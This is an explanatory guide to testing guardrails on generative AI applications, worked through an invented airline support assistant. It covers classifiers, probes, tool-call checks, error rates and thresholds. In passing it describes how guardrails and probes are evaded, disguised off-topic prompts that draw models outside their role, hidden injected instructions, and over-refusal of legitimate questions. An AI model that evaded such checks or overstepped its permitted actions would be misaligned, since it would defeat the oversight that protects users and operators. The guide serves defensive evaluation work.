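# Validating the guardrails of generative AI applications before and after deployment

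## What guardrails are and what it means to validate them

In a product built on a language model, a guardrail is a check outside the model's own training that screens, blocks, changes or escalates an input, an output or an action. For example, a guardrail might remove account numbers from a customer's message or stop a coding assistant from deleting a database. Developers add guardrails because training alone does not make a model dependable. Trained models still produce confident falsehoods, go off topic, and sometimes follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Guardrails also make mistakes, both by letting through some violations (inputs, outputs or actions that break the product's written policy) and by blocking some conversations that comply with it.

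Validating a guardrail means gathering evidence on whether it does its job in the product, for the people who will use it. Guardrails AI, a company that publishes an open-source package of guardrails, listed its customers' three most common questions in *Reliable AI Though Simulation Testing Webinar* (2025): which guardrails they need, how effective their guardrails are, and how to know what is working.

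### The path of one message

An invented airline has a support assistant on its website that answers questions about fares and bookings, searches the airline's policy documents and can issue refunds. The application consists of the model, its instructions, the documents, the tools, the guardrails and the staff who support them. The airline's policy requires passengers to request a bereavement fare before they travel and a staff member to approve any refund above $200. A passenger writes that her father died on Monday and that she flew home yesterday. She asks for the bereavement discount as a refund and includes her card number.

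An input check can reject or alter a message before the model receives it, according to *Guardrails Process*, NVIDIA's guide to its guardrail software. Here the check masks the card number in her message and lets the rest through.

The application then searches the airline's documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It can run a second check at this point. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes one in an assistant for railway engineers. The software turns the question and each retrieved passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how closely each passage matches the question, and averages the results. If the average is below 0.3, it rejects the question. This catches both off-topic questions and failed searches. The assistant also compares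 its finished answer with the passages and requires a score of at least 0.5. Similarity is a weak test of truth, though, because sentences that contradict each other, such as "you can apply after travel" and "you cannot apply after travel", can be about the same thing and use nearly the same words.

Suppose the model drafts a reply that wrongly tells the passenger she may apply within 90 days. An output check can still catch the error. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, a model judges whether the retrieved passages support the draft. If they do not, the application sends a safe alternative.

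Suppose also that the model tries to issue a refund of $430. A check on the tool call examines the request before it is carried out. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) either let the call proceed, send the model corrective feedback so it can retry, or block the call and alert a person. After two failed retries, the block becomes permanent and the person receives the full history. The airline's refund goes to staff without a retry, simply because of its amount. The software in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* pauses the run in such cases, saves its state and resumes once someone has approved or rejected the action.

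NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also includes a check that steers longer conversations, though this short exchange did not need one. According to NVIDIA, input and output checks are the most common.

### How a check decides

The simplest guardrails are fixed rules, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, a list of banned phrases, or a ceiling on refunds. They are inexpensive and give the same result every time, but they are rigid. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that rule-based graders can miss misspelled or paraphrased content.

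A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text. A judge is a language model that labels conversations as acceptable or violating, usually after being given the written policy. When the policy changes, a classifier needs new examples, whereas with a judge such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer edits the policy text and the new rule applies at once. However, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform the judge, which can also be slow and expensive to run.

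A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes text. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best arrangement in the paper relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and passes the uncertain cases to a language model. It sent fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model, yet missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and attackers who adapted to the defence still often got through. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot see the activations, so the invented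 airline would have to rely on its supplier to run any probes.

Human approval can be a less reliable guardrail than it sounds. Anthropic tested it for Claude Code, its programming assistant, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one routine approval request with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, so careful owners of real systems may well do better. Still, one would expect people who click "approve" all day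 to refuse less over time, and an airline that sends every small refund to a clerk should expect some of the same decline.

### Two errors and the threshold between them

Two rates describe how well a guardrail performs. The miss rate is the share of real violations that it lets through:

miss rate = violations let through ÷ all violations

The false-block rate is the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly stops:

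false-block rate = acceptable conversations stopped ÷ all acceptable conversations

Statisticians call them the false negative rate and the false positive rate. They have different denominators, and neither can be calculated from the other.

Most classifiers and probes produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the guardrail fires. Suppose the airline's output check gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1, and staff have labelled 200 conversations as violating and 1,000 as acceptable to test it.

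| Threshold | Violations missed, of 200 | Miss rate | Acceptable conversations stopped, of 1,000 | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 5% | 60 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25% | 5 | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same check with a different threshold, and each change that reduces one kind of error increases the other. The airline picks 0.5. Whether that is the right choice depends on how bad a wrong fare promise is compared with refusing a grieving passenger, which the arithmetic can't settle. Kramár and colleagues made the same kind of judgement when they set their thresholds, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts.

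A guardrail can eliminate misses by blocking everything, or false blocks by passing everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when a program can eliminate both. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, an error-free guardrail exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether it breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but an idealised policy that depends on whether statements are true, or on what a program will do when run, is not. Every guardrail for such an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many strings.

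This result is weaker than it sounds because it sets no minimum average error rate, as Amer and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't rule out exact enforcement when outputs have a maximum length. An airline's replies are short and its fare rules are finite, so ordinary flaws in its checks will cause errors long before any logical limit does. The practical advice holds up better. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies about meaning or effect include a tolerated error rate, and that developers who need exact enforcement apply it to actions rather than text. The airline can enforce "no refund above $200 without approval" without exception at the tool call, but it can't do the same for "never mislead a passenger about fares".

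Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same trade-off in a real system. Its classifier starts with a quick filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the review cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous actions were real ones from employees' sessions, but there were only 52, so 17% is about nine misses.

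These rates are per action, and the rate per session can be much higher. If each check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a session of 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Whether that matters depends on what the guardrail does after it blocks an action. Anthropic tells the model why the action was refused, so that the model can look for a safer route, and involves the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A wrongful block then usually leads to only one retry. If one false alarm can interrupt the whole session, it is better to measure errors per session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its probes' thresholds on whole sessions for that reason.

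### Verification, validation and the Air Canada chatbot

Engineers separate two questions that everyday speech runs together. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the usual wording to the software engineer Barry Boehm in 1984: verification asks "am I building the product right?" and validation asks "am I building the right product?" For NASA, verification means evidence that the system meets every "shall" in its specification, while validation means that it works as its users expect in the environment it is for. NIST, the US standards institute, borrows its definition from the quality standard ISO 9000, which ties validation to the requirements of a specific intended use. (Software manuals also use "validate" for what a guardrail does to a single message. That is a different sense of the word.)

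A guardrail can pass the first test and fail the second. If Air Canada's specification had required only that answers about fares stay on topic and link to the relevant policy page, a check that enforced it perfectly would still have approved the answer that led to the tribunal case.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument in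 *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the customer had no reason to check one page against another, and that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether it used AI at all. The ruling therefore doesn't fully support the common use of the case as a warning about generative AI, but the case is still an example of an application failing its users. The tribunal required reasonable care, which is far less than perfection, but an airline can hardly claim to have taken reasonable care without checking what its assistant tells people.

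### Testing the model and testing the application

A good score for a model does not show that the application built on it works. The Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that a general-purpose model that invents things might fabricate a historical fact, while a customer-service assistant with the same fault might make up a refund policy. No public leaderboard covers the invented airline's fare rules. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* accordingly describes an outside test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, not of the model inside it.

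The same caution applies to a guardrail tested by itself, because even an excellent classifier could stop nothing, depending on how the application runs it. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents software in which an input check starts at the same time as the model by default, so the model may already have used a tool by the time the check fires. *Quickstart* describes another OpenAI package, which by default continues as normal when a guardrail fails to run. OpenAI also warns that when several models pass work along a chain, input checks run only for the first model and output checks only for the last.

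IMDA therefore recommends testing at two levels. Output testing treats the application as a closed box and checks whether its behaviour is acceptable. Component testing runs one part alone, or switches it off and measures what changes. Component testing is worth doing even when the outputs are acceptable, because an assistant that retrieves the wrong documents can still give the right answer and may give a wrong one next time.

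### Why people looked to self-driving cars

The airline's staff cannot test every message that passengers might send. Developers of self-driving cars had already faced this problem, and some of their methods reached language applications through people who had worked on both. Shreya Rajpal, the co-founder of Guardrails AI, worked on self-driving technology at Drive.ai and Apple before she released the company's guardrail package in March 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Shreya Rajpal*. Guardrails AI's *Introducing Snowglobe* (2025), which announced a product that simulates users, says that cars and AI agents are both hard to test because their possible inputs are infinite. It reports that Waymo drove more than 20 million miles on real roads before launch and more than 20 billion in simulation. Vehicle engineers also usually defined a car's operating domain, the conditions in which it should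 work, before testing it there. Guardrails AI was selling a simulator when it made this comparison, and engineers dispute how far the comparison holds.

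## Deciding what the guardrail must do and where the application may be used

The invented airline's assistant handles one million conversations a month. Without a guardrail, it would break the airline's policy in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 conversations. The managers worry that the assistant will mislead somebody or give money away, but that worry is too vague to test a guardrail against. They first have to list the failures that matter, write a policy precise enough for labeling conversations, and decide how many errors of each kind they can accept. They also have to state which conversations the assistant is meant to handle.

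### From worries to hazards

Safety engineers define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and they rate its risk by how severe and how likely the harm is. IMDA suggests two ways to list hazards. A company can take a published catalogue of AI risks and remove the ones that do not apply, which is more thorough, or it can start with what would hurt its customers and itself most, which is quicker. IMDA's own short catalogue has five entries: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are messages written to make an application misbehave.

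Resaro started from a similar list of risks for Singapore Airlines' search assistant and rated each one with the airline's existing safeguards in place. Inaccuracy remained a key concern because wrong information about travel requirements could lose the airline money and damage its reputation, so Resaro mainly tested whether the assistant's answers were accurate and complete.

IMDA would rate severity higher for an application that faces the public or connects to other systems, and likelihood higher for one that acts without human review or lets users type freely. All of this applies to the invented airline's assistant. Its managers arrive at this list:

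| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood without a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates a fare or refund rule | Major | Many times a day |
| Gives advice on health, visas or other matters outside its purpose | Major | Several times a day |
| Tries to pay a refund above $200 without approval | Minor | About once a day |
| Reveals another passenger's booking | Critical | A few times a week |

The severity labels come from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. It classes a serious error as major if it affects a few people and critical if it affects many. A misstated fare hurts one passenger, but it would move up a category if the application repeated the mistake to hundreds.

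Volume distorts likelihood ratings too. In one example, Khlaaf rates a hazard "occasional" if its probability is between 0.1% and 10%, or if it will happen several times. At a million conversations a month, the two descriptions no longer match, because a probability of 0.1% means 1,000 events. It is therefore better for the airline to rate likelihood in events per month. Before launch these numbers are guesses, and Khlaaf calls estimating the probability of AI failures an open problem.

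### Failures that no single part causes

Khlaaf also argues that AI developers have borrowed the wrong tools for finding hazards. In one of them, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. This suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design removes it. A second copy of a program has the same bug, so it doesn't provide the protection that a spare pump does when the first one breaks. Khlaaf adds that learned models are even harder to analyze, because their design determines how they learn and not what they learn.

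Her argument limits what the airline can conclude from a guardrail's miss rate, though the rate still has meaning. A pump that fails once in 10,000 hours will fail at the same rate in any factory that treats it the same way. But a guardrail that misses 10% of violations might miss nearly all of those in Portuguese and hardly any in English, so its miss rate changes with the mix of passengers. Anyone who finds a message that gets past the guardrail can also send it again.

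For failures that arise between parts, Khlaaf points to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists its five steps, which the airline could apply to refunds like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent and set the system's boundary. The airline wants to avoid paying refunds it does not owe.
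2. Map who controls what, and what feedback comes back. The assistant sends refund requests to the payment system, which returns a confirmation.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. A refund could go to the wrong person or go out twice.
4. Work out why that might happen. If the confirmation is slow, the model may conclude that the request failed and repeat it.
5. Write a constraint that prevents it.

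Suppose the refund is $150. Both requests are under the $200 limit, so the check passes both, and the passenger receives $300 without anyone's approval. The model, the check and the payment system each worked as designed. The limit has to apply to the total refunded on a booking, and testing the check on single requests would never have revealed this.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to models that use tools. They identify the people affected and what each of them values, then turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, a calendar assistant moves a work meeting that clashes with a user's appointment at a sexual health clinic, then tells colleagues the reason. The resulting requirement is that emails contain no private details unless the user authorises it. Software outside the model enforces this when the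 model calls a tool. It blocks some sequences of actions, requires others, allows safe ones and asks the user about the rest.

Doshi and colleagues checked a small formal model of this design. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found a leak, and with them it found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length. This is early work, and they had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since a rule against sending private data won't protect the appointment if it is mislabeled "public".

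### Writing a policy that people can apply

"Never mislead a passenger about fares" is a fine principle, but two employees could label the same conversation differently under it. An ordinary classifier would reproduce that disagreement because, as OpenAI points out, it is trained only on the labels, not on the policy itself.

Borderline examples help to fix the meaning. The policy in *PL-Guard* (2026), a guardrail that combines a language model with logical rules, tells the guardrail to treat figurative phrases as harmless unless the user clearly asks for real-world harm. The airline's version could define a violation as any reply that states a price, deadline or condition that differs from the current fare page, and then settle some awkward cases:

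- "You can usually claim within 90 days" is a violation, because "usually" does not make a false deadline true.
- Explaining an old rule to a passenger whose ticket it still covers is acceptable.
- "I can't confirm that, but here is the fare page" is acceptable, even though it is unhelpful.
- A passenger who writes "kill my booking" wants a cancellation.

A judge given the policy may still not follow it. *LPG* (2026), which describes a guardrail for custom policies, reports that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and rely on general ideas of safety from their training. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses this by training a guardrail on the same content under different policies, with the correct label recalculated for each one. The airline can easily test for this weakness by changing one rule, such as the deadline for bereavement claims, and checking whether the guardrail's verdicts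 change with it.

### How many errors to tolerate

IMDA advises companies to set their pass marks before testing, so that nobody changes them after seeing the results. For severe or illegal outcomes, it recommends "hard gates", where a single failure requires more work. For other outcomes, a company can compare the application with human staff, an earlier version or a small trial. The default pass mark in Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, is 95% safe responses to 1,600 provocative prompts, though a single piece of harmful specialised advice still triggers an investigation. IMDA acknowledges that passing a hard gate shows only that the developer has dealt with the known cases.

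The airline can get further by putting a price on each error. Suppose a missed violation costs it $800, roughly what the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay, and a wrongful block costs $5 in staff time. Applied to a month's conversations, the three thresholds from the airline's earlier trial work out as follows:

| Threshold | Violations missed | Acceptable conversations stopped | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
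| 0.3 | 50 | 59,940 | $339,700 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 19,980 | $179,900 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 4,995 | $224,975 |

The airline's choice of 0.5 turns out to be the cheapest, though 0.8 would be cheaper if a wrongful block cost $10.

Staff then read the 20 acceptable conversations that the check had stopped in the trial. Half involve old fare rules, which the policy did not yet cover. The developers add the borderline examples, and in a new trial the false-block rate falls to 1% while the miss rate stays at 10%. The airline adopts those rates as its limits for the guardrail as a whole. In a month, a guardrail at these limits lets through 100 violations and wrongly stops 9,990 acceptable conversations, at a cost of $129,950.

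A guardrail with a low overall miss rate can still miss the most serious violations. If ten of the month's 1,000 violations reveal another passenger's booking, the guardrail could miss all ten and stay within the 10% limit. The airline therefore handles that hazard separately, with a rule that the booking tool returns only the signed-in passenger's records.

The prices also leave out the part of the harm that falls on the passenger, who has no say in the calculation. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark. Trail of Bits disagrees, at least for risks to the public, and told the US government that legislatures and regulators should help set the level of acceptable risk. For a fare assistant, consumer law already limits that level to some extent, as the Air Canada case showed.

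### The operating domain, from cars to language models

All these rates depend on the assumption that passengers ask about the things the airline planned for. Vehicle engineers make the corresponding assumption explicit in a car's operating domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the usual definition, whose conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below 45 miles an hour, without snow. This helps testing because "safe" then means safe under these conditions, and evidence can support that claim.

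Experts usually define the operating domain by hand early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Regulators increasingly expect a defined domain. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the operating domain, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

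Khlaaf proposed in 2023 to extend the idea to AI systems in general. She objected that most auditors examined a model's general properties without asking where anyone would use it, and nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model across every possible use. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

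Her version of the domain has five categories: the application's field, the people involved, the "vectors" through which harm can enter or spread (such as training data or a user interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and record the hazards they find. One entry concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The field is human health, the vector is training data, the characteristic is race, and the likely effect is missed cancers in people with darker skin.

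This is useful for finding hazards, and would prompt the airline to ask how its assistant treats passengers who write poor English. It is less useful for setting a boundary. A car can detect snow, but "human health" and "race" are discussion topics that give software nothing to check when a message arrives. The airline still has to write its own narrower statement that the assistant handles fares, baggage and refunds for the airline's own flights, in English and Spanish, and does not advise on visas, medical fitness to fly, or other airlines' rules.

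Another reason to keep the domain narrow, according to Doshi and colleagues, is that developers can rarely state precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. But a narrow domain also has a drawback. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends operating domains for railway AI, warns that revising one after conditions change is slow and expensive. This will be a bigger problem for an airline that adds routes and fare types every season than for a railway.

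### When users leave the domain

An operator can confine a robotaxi to mapped streets, and the car can pull over if snow starts to fall, but a text box accepts anything a user types. The airline cannot stop a passenger from asking whether it is safe to fly after heart surgery, so its application has to recognise each out-of-domain request and respond suitably. This check is itself a guardrail, with its own miss rate and false-block rate. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes such a check, warns that wrongful rejections may affect some groups of users more than others.

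Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to an assigned job without a separate guardrail. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and sent each one 3,351 exam questions that it should refuse. They then had a model rewrite the questions to look like part of the assistant's job. In English, Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 70% of the plain questions but only 4% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 98% and 63%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused over 99% of both, but also refused about 5% of the questions it should have answered.

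Much stronger models have replaced these, so the scores are out of date. The differences between one company's large and small models may last longer. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of the plain questions and its small Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 8%, which is a concern for anyone who picks a small model to save money. The attempted fixes also showed the familiar trade-off between refusing disguised questions and answering legitimate ones. A reminder to focus on the instructions raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, but it also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rejections of legitimate questions from 3% to 43%.

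Exam questions are also easy to recognise as off topic. The airline's hard cases are questions that are only partly on topic, such as "Can I fly at 36 weeks pregnant?" The assistant should answer the part about the airline's rules but not the medical part. Tests of the boundary need many such cases. They also need whole conversations, because answering one off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. In a test of a human-resources assistant, Llama's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53% after it had answered a disguised one, although some other models' rates stayed steady.

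The policy must also state what happens after the guardrail detects a problem. The assistant in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which supports scientists who submit protein structures to a public database, turns away clearly irrelevant messages before it searches any documents. If a question passes that filter but the documents don't answer it, the assistant is instructed to say so and direct the user elsewhere. Refusal can be the wrong response to a person in trouble. The customer-service agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable and directs vulnerable customers to other help, such as a specialist team's phone line. The airline's assistant should quickly connect a passenger stranded abroad without medication to a human, even though the request is outside its domain.

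### What companies in Singapore chose to test

Companies faced these decisions in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or in preparation for release, and the testers had to examine the whole application. Twelve applications served internal users and five external ones, and in most cases a human reviewed the work.

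According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, deciding what to test was difficult. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with industry rules, and content safety. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. Such benchmarks leave out each company's own rules and don't account for different tolerances for error, which are lower in a hospital than at a customer-service desk. Most testers built their own test sets, and many added red-teaming or simulation for unusual cases.

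Even similar applications led to different tests. Changi Airport's chatbot and Singapore Airlines' assistant both answer travellers' questions, but the chatbot's owner worried most about user safety, public trust and reputation. The testing firm Prism Eval therefore gave it prompts meant to draw out misinformation, hate, help with crime and other harmful content, according to IMDA.

The pilot's four recommendations are that companies should test the risks that matter in their own context, expect to create test data because nobody has the right data ready, examine the steps inside the application as well as its outputs, and use language models as judges only with careful design and calibration against human judgments. This is sensible advice from practitioners, but it is weaker as evidence because the summary gives no failure rates and does not show that the tested applications became safer.

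A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and added AI agents to the scope (Siew, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, 2025). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). IMDA published the final version of its starter kit in January 2026, adding biased decisions to the four risks in the draft. In April, Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI (EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026), and in May it announced a programme to accredit testing firms. The starter kit rules out a universal pass mark, so the airline will have to justify its 10% and 1% itself.

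## Measuring missed violations and wrongful blocks

The invented airline has set limits of 10% for missed violations and 1% for wrongful blocks. To find out whether its guardrail meets them, it needs a test set of conversations that people have already labelled as violating or acceptable. Running the guardrail on these conversations and counting its mistakes is quick, but finding the right conversations and labelling them correctly takes much longer, and errors in either can badly distort the result.

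### Finding the cases

Violations occur in one conversation in 1,000, so staff would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 200 violations. Before launch, there are no conversations to read, so the airline can send the assistant questions from old customer emails and keep the wrong answers. Staff can also write cases for hazards that have not occurred yet.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, built a test for Taiwanese users, whose slang other guardrails often misread. They started with about 25,000 real conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and 75,000 posts from a popular forum. After removing duplicates, they used two commercial moderation tools to select 2,939 prompts for labelling. At least two people labelled each prompt separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 669 prompts unsafe.

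Such a filter saves a lot of reading, but it finds only the violations it can detect. Chu and colleagues took their safe examples from prompts the tools had scored low for toxicity, so any unsafe slang the tools missed would count as safe. Low-scoring prompts are also less likely to be blocked by mistake, which makes a guardrail's false-block rate look better than it is. The airline can reduce both problems by labelling a random sample of the conversations its filter left out.

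The most informative cases lie close to the boundary. Chu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 882 safe prompts into more harmful versions, and people kept the 633 that were truly unsafe. XSTest, one of the public test sets that Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues used in *CourtGuard* (2026), contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words. The airline can write pairs that differ in a single detail:

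- "You must request the bereavement fare before you travel" is correct.
- "You must request the bereavement fare before you travel home" is a violation.

If a guardrail gives both sentences the same label, it is labeling them by topic instead of applying the rule. It therefore makes sense to count a pair as passed only if both labels are right.

### Labelling them correctly

Labellers need the written policy and instructions on which aspect of a reply to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, people scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. They judged whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions for a crime could count as harmful even if they would not work. The airline needs almost the opposite rule, because a reply that gives the wrong deadline is a violation even if the model was trying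 to help. The study's hired labellers also had to pass a ten-example quiz before starting, a precaution that takes little effort.

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so researchers often report kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two employees each label a sixth of the airline's 1,200 test conversations as violating, and they agree on 95% of them. They would agree on 72% by chance (1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6), so their kappa is 0.82, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label responses to several kinds of attack, and the average kappa was 0.79. For one kind, all three agreed on 92% of the responses, yet kappa was only 0.53. This happens when nearly every item gets the same label, because people then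 often agree by chance.

Low agreement usually means the policy has a gap, and the remedy is to add a rule and relabel the affected conversations. Labels can still be wrong when agreement is high, since two employees can share the same outdated idea of a fare rule.

Published labels contain many apparent errors. Suleymanov and colleagues built a guardrail in which two language models generate opposing arguments about whether a response breaks a written policy, and a third classifies the response. When the guardrail flagged a response that a public test set had labelled safe, three people reviewed it and changed the label only if all three judged it a violation. They changed 14.7% of the labels sampled from the BeaverTails test set and 14.4% of those sampled from ToxicChat. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 4 rose from 50% to 63% when measured against the corrected BeaverTails labels.

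This audit is biased because the reviewers looked only at cases where the output of the researchers' own guardrail differed from the original label. Corrections could therefore only improve that guardrail's score, and errors it shared with the original labellers went uncorrected. Some of the original labels may also have been right under the rules the labellers followed. Still, the unanimous verdicts suggest that a guardrail's apparent mistakes are often labelling errors.

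Even a few wrong labels can distort the measurement of a low rate. Suppose ten of the airline's 1,000 conversations labeled acceptable actually contain violations, and the guardrail catches nine of them. The test counts these nine as wrongful blocks, so an actual wrongful-block rate of 1% appears as about 1.9%. Staff should reread every conversation where the guardrail and the label disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

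### Keeping some cases back

Once developers have used a test case to improve a guardrail, that case no longer shows how the guardrail handles unfamiliar conversations. The airline used the 1,200 conversations from its first trial to improve the policy, so the second trial needs 1,200 new ones that nobody has used to write rules, adjust instructions or choose a threshold. Near-miss pairs should stay together, either in the development set or in the test set, because a developer who has seen one half can guess the other.

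Using the test set to choose a guardrail also makes it unreliable for measuring that guardrail's performance. If the airline tries ten guardrails on the same conversations and picks the best, part of that guardrail's lead is probably luck. *False Floors* (2026), a paper on software that chooses which model should answer each request, criticises a benchmark that compared such software with the single best model. That model was chosen using the evaluation data, which can only make it look better.

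### Why most blocks can be wrong

In the second trial, the guardrail catches 180 of 200 violations and wrongly stops 10 of 1,000 acceptable conversations. That makes 180 of its 190 blocks correct, or 95%. Statisticians call this share precision. It seems to promise that staff who review blocked conversations will rarely waste their time, but a month of real traffic looks very different:

- The guardrail catches 90% of 1,000 violations, which is 900.
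- It wrongly blocks 1% of 999,000 acceptable conversations, which is 9,990.
- Its precision is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990), or 8.3%.

The miss rate and false-block rate are the same as in the trial. Precision falls sharply because the test set has one violation for every five acceptable conversations, while real traffic has one for every 999. Catching every violation would raise precision only to 9.1%. Reducing wrongful blocks would help far more. With the same miss rate and a false-block rate of 0.05%, the guardrail would wrongly block about 500 conversations a month, and 64% of its blocks would be right. The airline would need a much larger test to establish such a low rate, since 1,000 conversations would produce an average of only 0.5 wrongful blocks.

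A guardrail with 8.3% precision can still be worth having. This one cuts the monthly cost of the airline's errors from $800,000 to $129,950. That saving depends on wrongful blocks staying cheap, which they do if the conversation simply goes to an employee. It also depends on employees staying alert when 11 out of 12 alarms are false, and Anthropic's test of human approval gives reason to doubt that they will.

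### Choosing a threshold

The prices of the two errors, $800 for a miss and $5 for a wrongful block, also determine where to set the threshold. Blocking a conversation is worthwhile if the expected cost of letting it through is higher:

chance of a violation × $800 > chance that it is acceptable × $5

This holds when the chance of a violation is above 0.62%, or about 1 in 161. To apply the rule, staff group the test conversations by score and estimate how many of each kind a month of real traffic would contain. These figures use the first trial, before the airline improved the check:

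| Score | Violations per month | Acceptable conversations per month | Chance of a violation | Worth blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 50 | 39,960 | 0.12% | No |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 150 | 14,985 | 0.99% | Yes |
| Above 0.8 | 750 | 4,995 | 13% | Yes |

This is why 0.5 was the cheapest of the three thresholds. At $10 for each wrongful block, the cut-off would rise to 1.2% and rule out blocking the middle group. If the airline skipped the conversion to real traffic, it would wrongly conclude that it should block conversations that scored between 0.3 and 0.5, because 10 of the 50 in the test set (20%) were violations.

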